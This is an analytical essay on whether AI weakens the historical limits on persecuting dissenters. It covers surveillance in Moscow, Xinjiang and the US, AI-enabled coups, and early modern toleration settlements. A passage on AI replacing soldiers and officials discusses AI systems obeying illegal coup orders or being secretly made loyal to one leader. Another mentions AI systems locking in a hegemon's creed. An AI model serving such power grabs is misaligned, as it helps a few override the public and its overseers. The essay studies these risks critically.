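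The Moscow metro introduced facial recognition as a convenient way for passengers to pay. By 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many former protesters also said police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had started. A 2022 Russian law restricts how organisations handle biometric data, but it exempts law enforcement and the intelligence services.

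The system in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, is the closest current parallel to a church inspecting its parishioners. It combines medical, biometric, location and phone data, and officials can record that someone donated to a mosque or preached without permission. Investigators found that the authorities used simple rules, rather than machine learning, to decide whom to detain. AI helped to gather the information, but the authorities needed very little of it to choose their victims. They also didn't need to choose accurately, because they were willing to detain people in large numbers. This makes the calibration dilemma, the trade-off between missing opponents and punishing innocent people, less reassuring. A government can accept punishing innocent people when they belong to a minority whose support it doesn't need.

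The comparison shows that similar tools exist under very different governments, but not that they have similar consequences. The researchers looked for features that help authoritarian rule and left those that restrain it for later work. They also chose systems with enough public information in English, so the six may not be typical.

The restraints on surveillance seem to differ a great deal between democracies and Xinjiang. Amsterdam dismantled its fraud detector after a series of audits for bias. In the United States, Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities, but Crow's Nest reported that at least ten local governments had recently moved to restrict or drop them. People in Xinjiang can't vote their system out. But the protection in democracies is far from complete. Flock's camera data belong to many separate customers, including businesses and homeowners'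 associations, and informal sharing has given federal agencies a way around state laws that restrict the use of such data.

### Buying a surveillance state

China built its surveillance system over decades, but a government that is only starting to become authoritarian can now buy important parts of such a system ready-made. Carrozza and colleagues think AI may do the most harm under governments of this kind. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a study in which 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance.

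Repression in China helps create these products. Beraja and colleagues found that a company's software output rose by almost half in the two years after it won its first security contract from an area with recent unrest. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Their new software included commercial products as well as tools for the police.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues also report that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States or in Chinese exports of other advanced technologies. The imports of Chinese surveillance AI also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. This doesn't show that the technology caused the decline, because a government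 already becoming more repressive has an obvious reason to buy it. We also don't know how well these systems work in a country without China's network of local officials and informers.

### What is still a forecast

Some of the most alarming accounts are hypothetical. Ball imagines the FBI using hundreds of AI personas to infiltrate American protest groups, so that police can arrest the organisers as soon as they take to the streets. Ball argues, perhaps rightly, that all the necessary technology already exists and is widely used.

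Tech Policy Press' *How AI is powering transnational repression* lists both AI tools that governments have used against critics living abroad and tools that they could use. Such tools matter here because dissenters in early modern Europe could often escape by crossing a border. According to the article, knowledge of transnational repression is incomplete, partly because victims take serious risks by reporting it.

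Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AGI could make a state despotic by automating decisions that officials now make, or leave it too weak to govern if private groups with AGI became more effective than the state.

In the cases researchers have documented, AI mostly identifies people, ranks them or removes what they write, and humans still make the arrests.

### Loyalty: officials who refuse

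A ruler can know exactly where his opponents are and still fail to act against them. On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms detained him at his holiday home in Crimea, and the next day they sent tanks into Moscow. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Their main opponent, Boris Yeltsin, was in the Russian parliament building, with a large crowd around it.

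The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August, with the KGB's elite Alpha unit in a leading role. Accounts differ on how firm the order was, but Alpha's officers were unwilling to attack and other commanders held back. The defence minister withdrew the troops the next day and the coup collapsed. Better surveillance would not have helped the plotters, because they already knew where Yeltsin was.

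Refusing an order doesn't always stop it from being carried out. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, his troops went in under other officers, and a military court sentenced him to five years in prison. One person's refusal is easy to deal with if everyone else obeys, but refusal becomes a serious check when many people refuse together, or when each of them expects the others to.

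Officials in ordinary government departments can resist more quietly, by delaying orders, leaking documents or finding reasons not to cooperate. Nagawa, in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects AI to expose this resistance by combining officials' records. For example, to find the source of a leak, a minister could have an AI system compare every official's document access, messages and movements with the dates of the newspaper stories.

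This kind of surveillance could also prevent officials from refusing together. The Alpha officers were able to discuss the order and learn that their colleagues had the same doubts. A ruler who could read those conversations might transfer the doubters before giving the order, and the officers who remained would each assume they were alone in their doubts. Leaders would not have to punish many people, because officials who expected surveillance would stop confiding in one another.

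The evidence so far that AI can expose officials is stronger than the evidence that it can make them loyal. China's Zero Trust system caught thousands of officials, but other officials were powerful enough to have it rolled back. People who operate surveillance can also use it for their own purposes. In November 2026 Crow's Nest reported that officers in four American police departments faced investigation, charges or arrest for misusing licence-plate data. An officer who wanted to help a conspiracy could abuse the same access.

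### Replacing the people who might refuse

Anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed soldiers to use force, officials to keep the government running, and many others to go along. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check altogether. If AI systems could do these jobs, a small group, or even one person, could seize power without their cooperation.

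Even a fairly loyal army can be unreliable in a coup, and replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons could greatly reduce the risk of refusal. Suppose a coup needs ten military units, and each has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If autonomous weapons that always obey replace nine of the units, the chance rises to 80%. In reality, soldiers' decisions influence one another, so the 11% figure could be considerably higher or lower.

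The coup leaders might not need to replace the whole army either. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces stayed out of the way. A country could therefore become vulnerable while most of its soldiers were still human. Those soldiers could still resist, but they would have to fight, whereas the Alpha officers only had to do nothing.

A leader who came to power legally could gain a similar advantage inside the government. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025), an essay about Elon Musk's cost-cutting project in the US government, describes the number of civil servants as "ballast", because a new president's orders often have little effect until those people change what they do. If AI replaced most of them, a president could change the government's behaviour almost immediately. That would also help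 a good president carry out popular reforms, so the danger comes from removing the people who could object to a bad one.

This forecast assumes that the AI systems would obey illegal orders. Their designers could train them to refuse, or someone could secretly make them obey a different leader. Rulers also still depend on the engineers who build and maintain the systems. No government has yet replaced enough of its soldiers or officials with AI to test the argument.

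However, AI can make people less likely to refuse even before it replaces them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to recommend targets in Gaza. The military said that analysts checked whether each target met the requirements of international law. Investigative journalists reported that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly confirming that the target was male, although the system misidentified people about 10% of the time. If that account is right, analysts could still reject a target but had almost no time to find a reason to.

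### Which limits have changed

AI has clearly made it easier to find out what people do in public. A police force with facial recognition can identify a stranger in a crowd, which no parish priest or inquisitor could do. Private belief remains much harder to observe, and people who know they are being watched have more reason to hide what they believe.

Surveillance now requires fewer staff, but arresting and guarding people requires almost as many as before. This is enough to make repression more selective, though there is little evidence from China that it has made repression cheaper overall.

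AI has not removed the limit on loyalty anywhere, and there is only weak evidence that it has eased this limit. Leaders can watch their subordinates more closely, but they still need enough of them to obey. This limit could disappear more abruptly than the other two, because a small autonomous force might be enough to seize power long before AI could do most of the work of governing.

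## Why rulers came to tolerate dissent

Most rulers who first tolerated dissenters still thought them wrong, and many hoped to convert them later. Historians disagree about why these rulers stopped persecuting dissenters. The answer matters here because very capable AI would remove some of the possible reasons, such as a shortage of reliable officials, and might leave others in place.

### Stalemate and exhaustion

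The traditional explanation is that Catholics and Protestants fought until it was clear that neither could win. The historian Herbert Butterfield, its best-known advocate, thought toleration came from spiritual and material exhaustion. France fits well. Eight civil wars between 1562 and 1598 failed to destroy the Huguenots (French Calvinists), and Henry IV then issued the Edict of Nantes. Liberty Magazine's *Reformation, Tolerance, and Persecution* adds that rulers who tolerated a minority because they had failed to destroy it generally expected the arrangement to be temporary.

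In *The Institutional Foundations of Religious Freedom*, Koyama (2021) objects that the timing is wrong. He dates the worst religious violence to the decades after Luther's protest: the 1520s and 1530s in Germany, the 1530s to 1550s in England, and the 1540s to 1570s in France. Religious freedom came much later. His dates for Germany are doubtful, since the Thirty Years War of 1618–1648 killed millions there, although religion was only one of its causes.

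More seriously, a stalemate between states does not protect dissenters inside them. The Peace of Augsburg recognised that neither side could defeat the other, but it let most princes impose their own faith at home. As late as 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg began expelling about 20,000 Protestants. A stalemate within one country protects dissenters better, but only while they stay strong. The French crown took away the Huguenots' fortified towns in 1629, and after that they had no army to deter Louis XIV from revoking the Edict of Nantes.

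### What persecution cost

In *The Political Origins of Religious Liberty*, Gill argues that rulers relax religious restrictions when those restrictions threaten their hold on power, their revenue or economic growth. By 1689 England had so many Protestant dissenters that persecuting them was expensive, and earlier attempts had helped cause a civil war. Skilled dissenters had also been leaving for the Netherlands, one of England's main trading rivals. Gill sees the Toleration Act of 1689 as partly a response to this loss.

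Louis XIV's revocation of the Edict of Nantes shows what a ruler could lose by ending toleration. Gill says nearly 400,000 Protestants left France, though many historians put the number between 150,000 and 200,000. Roughly 20,000 of them went to Brandenburg-Prussia, whose ruler had invited them. Koyama cites research showing that their skills transformed the local textile industry.

Suppose a king has 100,000 dissenting subjects, who each pay 10 coins a year in tax. If he persecutes them, a fifth leave, and he loses 200,000 coins a year in tax. He also spends 4 coins a year on policing each of the 80,000 who stay, or 320,000 in total. Persecution therefore costs him 520,000 coins a year, and he will give it up if religious unity is worth less to him than that.

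Some kings accepted economic damage for the sake of religious unity, as Spain did when it expelled its Jews in 1492 and its Moriscos from 1609. Louis XIV may not have foreseen the damage from persecuting Protestants, because his ministers exaggerated how many had converted and did not expect so many to flee. But the economic costs affected how long his policy lasted. By the 1720s the authorities in Paris had stopped enforcing the laws against Protestants. One official reported that a family of timber merchants were bad Catholics but had an excellent reputation in business. French Protestants gained legal toleration in 1787.

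Gill and Owen (2017) point out that the Netherlands, Britain and the United States were the first modern countries to adopt toleration and also grew rapidly. This fits the idea that toleration helps economies grow, but trade may also have made these countries more willing to tolerate strangers.

### Strong states and general laws

In *Persecution and Toleration* (2019), Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama argue instead that religious freedom became possible only when states grew strong enough to do without religious unity. Their argument, which they summarise in *The Trouble in Getting to Denmark*, starts from a distinction between two kinds of law. Identity rules treat groups differently, such as nobles and commoners or Christians and Jews. General rules apply to everyone in the same way.

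Medieval governments relied on identity rules because they were easy to enforce. For example, the church's ban on usury made it hard for Christians to lend money at interest, so a king could sell Jews the exclusive right to do it. The lenders charged high rates, and the king taxed away most of the profit. Borrowers came to hate the lenders, which made it easy for the king to threaten lenders who did not pay him. A king who depended on this income could not treat Jews and Christians alike without losing it. He also needed the church to tell his subjects that he was their rightful ruler, and in return he enforced its creed.

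The Reformation damaged this bargain, because much of Europe no longer had one church that everyone accepted. Wars were also becoming more expensive, and rulers built bureaucracies that could tax the whole population and enforce contracts between strangers. A state that could do this needed a shared religion less. Koyama and Johnson distinguish this ability from unchecked power. The Ottoman sultan could confiscate any subject's property, but in 1700 the Dutch Republic collected 26 times as much tax per person as the Ottoman Empire, measured in silver.

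The economist James Robinson, replying to Koyama and Johnson, asks why a state that no longer needed the church would want religious freedom. Henry VIII took over the English church instead of separating it from the state. England built much of its modern state after 1688, while the law still kept Catholics out of Parliament. China had a powerful state for centuries without religious liberty. In precolonial West Africa, by contrast, people could generally worship as they liked, although they had little freedom of other kinds.

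Koyama and Johnson answer that strong states made religious freedom possible but not inevitable. They acknowledge that Poland had a weak state and little persecution, but they classify such cases as conditional toleration, which a ruler could end whenever it suited him. The distinction is fair, and their argument explains well how a ruler was able to grant religious freedom, but it explains less well why any ruler chose to.

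### Refuge in rival states

Hans Eicholz of Liberty Fund, another participant in the debate, thinks the missing cause is competition. Princes and cities wanted merchants, skilled workers and money for their wars, so they had a reason to accept people their rivals persecuted. Hamburg, which lived on foreign trade, welcomed Jewish settlers. Competition also made censorship harder. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that repression in early modern Europe often failed because thinkers and their books could cross borders.

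Some dissenters could worship as they wished without emigrating. *Enduring efforts to embrace dissenters* (Times Higher Education, 2007), a review by the historian Diarmaid MacCulloch, describes how people in the small territories of central Europe slipped across the border to worship. Thousands of Protestants walked out of Vienna every Sunday to attend services at a privileged Protestant castle. This infuriated the Catholic Habsburgs, but it took them a long time to gather the legal and military means to stop it.

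Koyama and Johnson agree that competition mattered but say it was not enough. India was also divided into competing states after the Mughal Empire declined, but it did not develop Europe's dynamism. In their view, Europe was unusual because its rulers competed by building up their states, and attracting refugees was one way to do that.

Italy is a more direct test, because around 1600 it was divided into about a dozen states, nearly all of which enforced Catholicism. An Italian Protestant who fled from one to another was hardly any safer. So having many states protects dissenters only if they can reach one whose rulers disagree with their persecutors or care more about trade than about doctrine.

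### The arguments for toleration

In 1553 Geneva burned Michael Servetus for denying the Trinity, with the support of the reformer John Calvin. Sebastian Castellio, a scholar in Basel, responded that people call anyone who disagrees with them a heretic. He argued that killing a man does not defend a doctrine, and that nobody could be certain enough about obscure points of doctrine to kill for them, since sincere Christians had argued about them for centuries.

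After his brother died in a French prison in 1685, Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant living in Rotterdam, asked what would happen if God had commanded the true church to use force. Every church believes it is the true one, so each would think the command was meant for it and persecute the others wherever it could. Bayle concluded that a just God could not have given such a command.

John Goodwin, an English minister writing during the civil wars of the 1640s, argued that rulers have only the powers that the people gave them. Before governments existed, he reasoned, nobody had the power to control anyone else's religion, so the people had no such power to give.

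The historian Perez Zagorin argues in *How the Idea of Religious Toleration Came to the West* (2003) that toleration became stable because many people came to accept a justification of this kind. Coffey, a historian who reviewed the book, finds this plausible but says Zagorin doesn't prove it, because an account of what great writers said can't show that they changed social attitudes or political events.

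Arguments for toleration were made long before rulers adopted it, which is a reason to doubt that the arguments persuaded them. Koyama notes that people had made such arguments since the fourth century, mostly with little effect. During the Reformation, whichever side was weaker called for toleration. Claydon (2006), reviewing Alexandra Walsham's *Charitable Hatred*, observes that advocates of restraint often changed their minds once they gained power. Modern ideas and wealth do not automatically lead to toleration either. In an article with the same title as his book, Gill reports that Argentina, Colombia and Mexico had less religious liberty than poorer countries such as Ecuador and Nicaragua.

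However, ideas can take a long time to spread, and rulers may ignore an argument until they have another reason to listen. Christian Wilhelm von Dohm helped persuade Emperor Joseph II to give Jews more rights in the 1780s, mainly by arguing that they would then be more useful to the state. Arguments may also affect what kind of protection dissenters get. A king who needs taxpayers can stop persecuting dissenters without conceding that they have any rights, but if he accepts Goodwin's argument, he concedes that he never had the authority to persecute them.

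### Neighbours who already lived together

Many people of different faiths were living side by side before philosophers justified it. In the German town of Biberach, which Benjamin Kaplan describes in *Divided by Faith* (2007), Lutherans and Catholics have shared a parish church almost continuously since 1548, because neither group could drive the other out. They drew up a timetable for services and put up a clock with two faces, one for each part of the church, so that neither side would overrun. According to The Christian Century, France set up courts with judges of both religions as early as the 1570s.

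Walsham studied similar restraint in England between 1500 and 1700. Few of the people who held back from persecution believed in religious liberty. Some were reluctant to denounce relatives and neighbours. Others feared that executions would create martyrs, or thought dissenters would be easier to watch if they did not have to hide. Claydon objects that people had these reasons throughout the period, so the reasons alone can't explain why executions for heresy became rarer. He suggests that the English gradually learned from experience that coercion strengthened dissent.

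Coexistence did not steadily turn into toleration. HNN's *Benjamin J. Kaplan* reports that Kaplan thinks toleration declined between about 1550 and 1750. Rulers could also end coexistence abruptly, since neighbours can quietly ignore an order but can do little about soldiers from elsewhere. Christians, Jews and Muslims had lived near one another in Spain for centuries before the monarchs expelled the Jews. The Ottoman Empire took in many of those Jews and generally protected its Christian minorities, but from the 1890s, as it weakened, it massacred Armenians in huge numbers.

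### One paid church or many sects

Governments that wanted religious peace also had to decide whether to keep an official church. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought they should. He believed governments should leave most trades alone, because customers reward good work. But a preacher who lives on donations, he argued, can attract more followers by teaching them to hate other sects and offering exciting new superstitions. Hume concluded that a wise ruler would pay the clergy good, fixed salaries to "bribe their indolence".

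Adam Smith quoted this passage at length in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He agreed that a secure income makes clergy lazy, but he thought the result was dangerous. In his view, comfortable clergy become learned gentlemen who can no longer move ordinary people. When energetic new preachers attack them, they can't compete, so they ask the government to persecute their rivals. Smith also doubted that rulers had set up official churches for Hume's reasons. He thought a sect had usually supported the winning side in a political conflict, then demanded in return that the government suppress its opponents and provide its clergy with an income.

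Smith wanted the government to favour no sect. He thought religious zeal was dangerous in a country with only one sect, or with two or three large ones. If there were hundreds or thousands of small sects, none could threaten the peace, and each preacher, surrounded by more opponents than friends, would have to learn moderation. Smith's example was Pennsylvania, where the law treated all sects equally even though the Quakers were the largest. He thought the plan would work even if the sects stayed fanatical, as long as the government left them alone and made them leave one another alone.

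James Madison made a similar argument in *Federalist 51* (1788), which defended the proposed US Constitution. He wrote that the security of religious rights depends on the "multiplicity of sects". In a country with three equal sects, any two can form a majority and oppress the third. With 300 equal sects, 151 would have to agree on a creed before they could impose it. Gill also expects religious freedom to do best where no denomination has a majority, because dominant churches usually want restrictions on their rivals, while minority churches want protection.

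Modern research supports the point on which Hume and Smith agreed. Gill cites studies finding that religious monopolies tend to reduce participation and belief. Muslim countries seem to be an exception, which he attributes to individual clergy there having to recruit their own followers. Hume's plan might therefore produce a quiet population, but it would leave minorities unprotected against a church that wants the government's help whenever it feels threatened. Smith and Madison have the better case if the aim is to protect dissenters.

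AI would change the argument, because Hume and Smith assumed that preachers were human. Secure funding would not make an AI system lazy about teaching an official creed, so an established church could overcome one of its oldest weaknesses. Smith's plan could also fail if hundreds of apparently separate sects all relied on the same few AI models.

### Where persecution succeeded

Histories of toleration mostly describe places where persecution failed, because where it succeeded there were no dissenters left to tolerate. No king negotiated a settlement with the Cathars, and the Spanish Inquisition destroyed the country's small Protestant groups within a few years of discovering them in the late 1550s. In Germany, the authorities crushed the radical preacher Thomas Müntzer and his followers in 1525.

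Studying only the conflicts that ended in a settlement can make persecution look much less effective than it was. Suppose 100 rulers try to destroy a religious minority, and 70 succeed while the other 30 give up and agree to a settlement. A historian who studied only the settlements would find that persecution had failed every time. If better tools raised the number of successes to 97, a historian who studied only the three remaining settlements would find the same thing.

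It can also mislead us about causes. Suppose 20 of the 30 minorities that survived had a friendly state nearby, as did 47 of the 70 that were destroyed. The share is about two-thirds in both groups, so refuge would have made no difference. But if we looked only at the survivors, refuge would seem important. This is why cases such as Spain and Italy are so useful. We can't compile a complete list of destroyed minorities, however, because for many of them the only surviving records are those of their persecutors.

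There is also some bias in the other direction. Rulers tended to attack groups they expected to defeat and leave stronger ones alone, so even a complete record of persecutions would overstate how well persecution would have worked against every group.

### Several AI powers or one

The table shows whether each reason for toleration would still apply if several powers had advanced AI, and if there were only one hegemon. Both cases assume that AI does most of the enforcement.

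| Reason for toleration | Several AI-armed powers | One hegemon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military stalemate | Stops them from conquering one another, but doesn't protect their own subjects | No opponent is strong enough |
| Cost of enforcement | Low | Low |
| Loss of taxpayers and skills | Matters until AI can do their work | Matters less, because nobody can leave |
| Refuge and foreign publishing | Possible if at least one power disagrees and people or messages can cross borders | None |
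| A state secure enough for general laws | Possible, and rivals give it a reason to attract people | Possible, but nobody can insist on it |
| Reluctance of neighbours and officials | Weak | Weak |
| Persuasion | Possible from inside and outside | Possible only from inside |

The example of the king with 100,000 dissenting subjects shows how these reasons interact. If AI makes policing ten times cheaper, persecution costs him 232,000 coins a year: 32,000 for policing and 200,000 in lost taxes. If there is also no other state for dissenters to move to, he loses no taxes and pays only 40,000 coins for policing, about a thirteenth of the original cost of persecution. So while a government still needs its people, the existence of other states protects dissenters more than the cost of policing does.

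This protection would weaken after AGI. If AI did all the work, a ruler would lose nothing economically when dissenters left, and other states would gain nothing economically by taking them in, even in a world with many powers. Governments could still accept refugees out of sympathy or to embarrass a rival, as Western governments did with Soviet defectors during the Cold War, but these motives are weaker than Prussia's need for weavers. Governments could also broadcast forbidden ideas across the border.

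After AGI, then, the existence of several powers would do more to preserve different creeds than to protect individual dissenters. It would still be an important obstacle to lock-in, because no single creed could govern the whole world, and a creed that held back research or the economy would put its followers at a disadvantage. The powers would also have to remain different from one another. Several AI-armed states that shared an orthodoxy, or had a treaty to return one another's dissenters, would protect dissent little better than the Italian states of 1600 did.

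Under a hegemon, most of these reasons would disappear or weaken greatly. Only general laws and persuasion could survive largely intact, and both would depend on what the rulers wanted.

### Whether persuasion could be enough

Persuasion could plausibly still move a ruler who had no rivals. In the third century BCE, the emperor Ashoka ruled most of the Indian subcontinent. He became a Buddhist, but in his inscriptions he told his subjects to honour all sects and warned that people who condemn other sects harm their own. No known military or financial pressure forced him to do this, although most of the evidence comes from the inscriptions themselves.

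Rulers who stood to gain from toleration may also have acted on principle. Koyama cites a historian who thought that Frederick William, the ruler who invited the Huguenots to Prussia, sincerely believed in toleration. Frederick William upheld it against his nobles and towns, who called it "a most injurious liberty". In 1967 the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco accepted a law that gave non-Catholics more freedom to worship in public. The Second Vatican Council had declared religious freedom a right two years earlier, and a government that called itself Catholic could not easily ignore the declaration. But Spain also wanted better relations with other Western countries, so outside pressure probably helped.

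A hegemon would also have less to fear from dissent. If Koyama and Johnson are right that strong states could safely adopt liberalism, the strongest state in history could adopt it with the least risk. This argument applies to rulers who persecute because they feel insecure, but not to those who persecute to save souls or defend the truth.

Persuasion would also have a very long time to work. If the chance that a hegemon's rulers abandon their creed is 5% per century, the creed has only about a 0.6% chance of lasting 10,000 years. But the loyal AI systems that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could block any change, even if the people nominally in charge were persuaded.

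Even without such systems, rulers could be persuaded to become less tolerant. In 313 the Roman emperors Constantine and Licinius allowed people to follow any religion. In 384 the senator Symmachus asked one of their successors to restore a pagan altar to the Senate house, arguing that no single path could lead people to so great a mystery. Bishop Ambrose of Milan argued against the request, and the emperor agreed with him. A hegemon's rulers could also use AI to decide which arguments reached them.

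Persuasion may therefore help, but dissenters under a hegemon would have almost nothing else to rely on, whereas those in early modern Europe also had armies, borders and the king's need for money. They would also have to persuade each new ruler. The Mughal emperor Akbar, who invited scholars of several religions to debate at his court, abolished the special tax on non-Muslims in 1564, but his great-grandson Aurangzeb brought it back in 1679.

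## Which protections for dissenters lasted, and which failed

Between 1555 and 1791, rulers and parliaments made many religious settlements, as laws, edicts or treaties, which were meant to protect dissenters without their having to win over each new ruler. Some protected minorities for centuries, while others failed once a strong ruler wanted to end them. Any safeguard against an AI-enforced orthodoxy would also have to survive a strong ruler who wanted to end it.

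A toleration settlement can end because a government withdraws its protections or because a broader right replaces them. Only the first is a failure, so a settlement's lifespan means little unless we also know why it ended.

### The Edict of Nantes

Henry IV's Edict of Nantes gave the Huguenots unusually generous terms in 1598. They could hold any public office and attend any university. They could worship in public wherever they had done so between January 1596 and August 1597, and in some other places, but not in Paris or within five leagues of it. They still had to pay tithes to Catholic priests and close their shops on Catholic feast days.

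The edict also gave Huguenots special courts, which could hear almost any case that involved them if one of the parties asked. The courts for Bordeaux and Grenoble each had one president and six councillors from each religion, but the Paris court at first had only one Huguenot among its sixteen councillors. The historian Diane Margolf's study of cases from the Paris court shows that it had to punish crimes while upholding the edict's order to forget what people had done to one another in the wars.

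The other guarantee was military. Musée protestant's *The Edict of Nantes* reports that the king let the Huguenots keep 150 places of refuge for eight years, 51 of them with garrisons. He also promised to pay the garrisons, but he put these promises in a separate royal warrant, called a brevet, rather than in the edict. History of War's *Edict of Nantes, 13 April 1598* explains that the high courts had registered the edict's articles, so the king could repeal them only through the same procedure, but he could withdraw a brevet at any time. According to the brevet, the Huguenots had agreed to trust the king's word and not press for a more binding form.

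The crown extended the promise several times, but in the 1620s the Huguenots fought three wars against Louis XIII and lost. Their leaders had negotiated for help from England and even Catholic Spain, which gave the king reason to distrust them. In the peace edict of 1629, reproduced in Musée protestant's *Edit de Nîmes du 20 juillet 1629* (2014), Louis ordered the rebel towns to demolish their fortifications within three months and kept hostages until they had finished. He confirmed the Huguenots' right to worship and kept the special courts. The editors comment that the Huguenots' status now depended only on the king's will.

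The next thirty years were fairly calm. Louis XIV then described a more patient method in memoirs for his son, quoted in *The Revocation of the Edict of Nantes* (van der Linden, 2022). He would grant the Huguenots nothing new and apply the existing edict "within the narrowest limits" that justice allowed. He closed churches that couldn't prove their right to exist, and abolished the special courts in 1669 and 1679. From 1681 officials lodged soldiers with Huguenot families to make them convert. When some communities in Languedoc armed themselves in 1683, royal troops killed about 4,000 people.

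Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes in 1685. In the preamble to the revocation, translated in Hanover Historical Texts Project's *Revocation of the Edict of Nantes* (1995), he claimed that most Huguenots had become Catholics, so the edict no longer had a purpose. He also said that the special courts had always been provisional. This had some basis, because Henry IV had planned to merge at least two of them into the ordinary courts once the reasons for having them had passed. The kings had described the edicts of 1598 and 1629 as "perpetual and irrevocable", and Louis described the 1685 edict that revoked them in the same way.

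The new edict's last article promised that Huguenots could stay in their homes undisturbed if they held no services. Three weeks later, van der Linden reports, the secretary of war told an official in Normandy to send more soldiers to the most stubborn families, so that they would stop believing the promise. The edict also forbade Huguenots other than ministers to leave France, but about 150,000 of the 730,000 had escaped by 1700. Many of the rest worshipped in secret until the Revolution restored their public services in 1789.

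The Edict of Nantes had lasted 87 years, of which the Huguenots had fortified towns for only the first 31.

### From Augsburg to Westphalia

The Peace of Augsburg had failed in a different way. It protected Catholic and Lutheran rulers from one another, but a subject who disagreed with his prince's religion usually had only the right to sell his property and leave. It did not recognise Calvinists, although several important princes became Calvinists after 1555. The two sides also disagreed about what the peace meant. By 1601 their quarrels had stopped the Holy Roman Empire from reviewing the judgments of its main court, and in 1608, ten years before war began, several Protestant princes walked out of the Diet, the empire's assembly.

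The Peace of Westphalia, the pair of treaties that ended the Thirty Years War in 1648, was largely an attempt to repair these faults. It added Calvinism to the recognised religions and used a date, rather than the ruler's choice, to settle where each could worship. A recognised church could keep worshipping wherever it had done so in 1624, whatever the ruler believed. Protestant negotiators had wanted 1618, before the war, while Catholics wanted a later year, after their early victories. *Amnestie und Normaljahre*, a handbook chapter on how early modern peacemakers chose such dates, treats 1624 as the best example.

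A date was much easier to apply than a principle. A judge didn't have to decide which church was true or which had suffered more, since he could ask witnesses which church had held services in the village that year. The drawback was that the rule didn't cover later conversions, so a community that converted in 1650 could not claim the same right to worship.

Accounts of how far the treaty limited rulers differ in emphasis. The Library of Congress' *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017) says princes could still choose a religion for their territory and force their subjects to conform, except those who had worshipped differently in 1624. Schmidt, in *The Peace of Westphalia as fundamental law of the complementary Empire-State*, thinks this exception in effect abolished the rule. He points out that a ruler who changed religion could no longer make his subjects follow him. Even people without a claim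 based on 1624 had freedom of conscience, although their ruler could expel them with three years' notice.

Saxony supports Schmidt's reading. Its ruler became a Catholic in 1697 to be elected king of Poland, but his subjects stayed Lutheran, and Saxony even went on chairing the Protestant group in the Diet. The treaty wasn't the only restraint on him, because he also needed his Lutheran nobles to approve taxes. The Habsburg emperors had kept most of their own lands out of the arrangement, so Protestants there had almost no protection outside Silesia and Lower Austria.

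The treaty also prevented the Catholic majority in the Diet from outvoting Protestants on religious questions. Whenever religion was at stake, members divided into a Catholic and a Protestant group, and both groups had to agree. Schmidt notes that the Diet rarely used separate voting, because the parties usually settled beforehand or dropped the matter. The rule could still have encouraged those settlements, since the larger side has good reason to compromise if the smaller one can block a decision. For the empire's main court, the treaty provided for 26 judges nominated by Catholics and 24 by Protestants.

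France and Sweden guaranteed the treaty. Schmidt says that Louis XIV used the guarantee to pressure German princes but never formally invoked it, and that historians still need to study its effect more closely. German Protestants would have had little reason to rely on Louis, who revoked the Edict of Nantes.

Religious disputes continued after 1648, but *The Early Eighteenth-Century German Confessional Crisis* (2016) explains that the parties increasingly fought them through law and diplomacy. The crisis it describes began in the Palatinate in 1719, when the Catholic ruler banned the Calvinists' catechism and took their half of the main church in Heidelberg, which they shared with Catholics. Prussia, Hanover and Hesse-Kassel retaliated by closing Catholic churches in their own territories. The emperor told the ruler to back down, and the Calvinists got their half back within a year.

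### The Salzburg expulsion as a test

The Protestants of Salzburg were in a much weaker position when their archbishop turned against them in 1731. Their families had practised Lutheranism secretly in the mountain valleys of this officially Catholic territory for two centuries, so they could not show that they had worshipped publicly in 1624. Under the treaty, the archbishop could expel them if he gave them three years to leave.

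*Die Emigration der Salzburger Protestanten* (Erker 2016) describes how Archbishop Firmian avoided even that. From 1727 he sent Jesuits into the valleys, and officials searched houses and burned Protestant books. The pressure united the Protestants, and in June 1731 they petitioned the Protestant members of the Diet, in the name of 19,000 people, for freedom to worship or permission to emigrate. In August, 150 representatives met to affirm their faith and stressed that they were not rebelling.

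Firmian declared them rebels anyway, because rebels had no claim to three years' notice. He gave labourers, servants and craftsmen eight days to leave, and householders one to three months, depending on their property. He later extended these deadlines slightly. His soldiers drove out about 4,000 of the poorer Protestants that winter, often keeping their children behind.

Those people found only temporary shelter in southern Germany, mainly in Memmingen, Ulm and Württemberg. In February 1732 the king of Prussia offered the Salzburgers land in East Prussia, where an epidemic had killed much of the population. He declared that anyone who accepted was a Prussian subject, paid for their travel and protected them on the road. Erker says about 16,000 set out between April and August, while Theibault, in *Salzburg Expulsion*, reports that 12,000 had settled in East Prussia by 1734. About 800 died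 on the way, 700 of them children. In all, Salzburg lost a sixth of its population.

Erker argues that Firmian did not strictly break the treaty's requirement of three years' notice, because the petition did not mention the Augsburg Confession, the Lutheran statement of faith that the treaty recognised, or explicitly ask for three years. This argument is hard to accept in full, because Firmian would hardly have needed to call the Protestants rebels if they clearly had no right to notice. Erker thinks nothing in the law justified keeping the children.

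The treaty therefore failed to give the Salzburgers even the limited protection it promised. France and Sweden did not rescue them, and the Protestant princes could not restore a right to worship that the treaty had never given the Salzburgers. The Palatine Calvinists, by contrast, had a recognised church and could show that someone had taken it. A powerful neighbour that wanted settlers saved most of the Salzburgers. Theibault calls the expulsion a public relations disaster for political Catholicism in Germany.

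### England's Toleration Act

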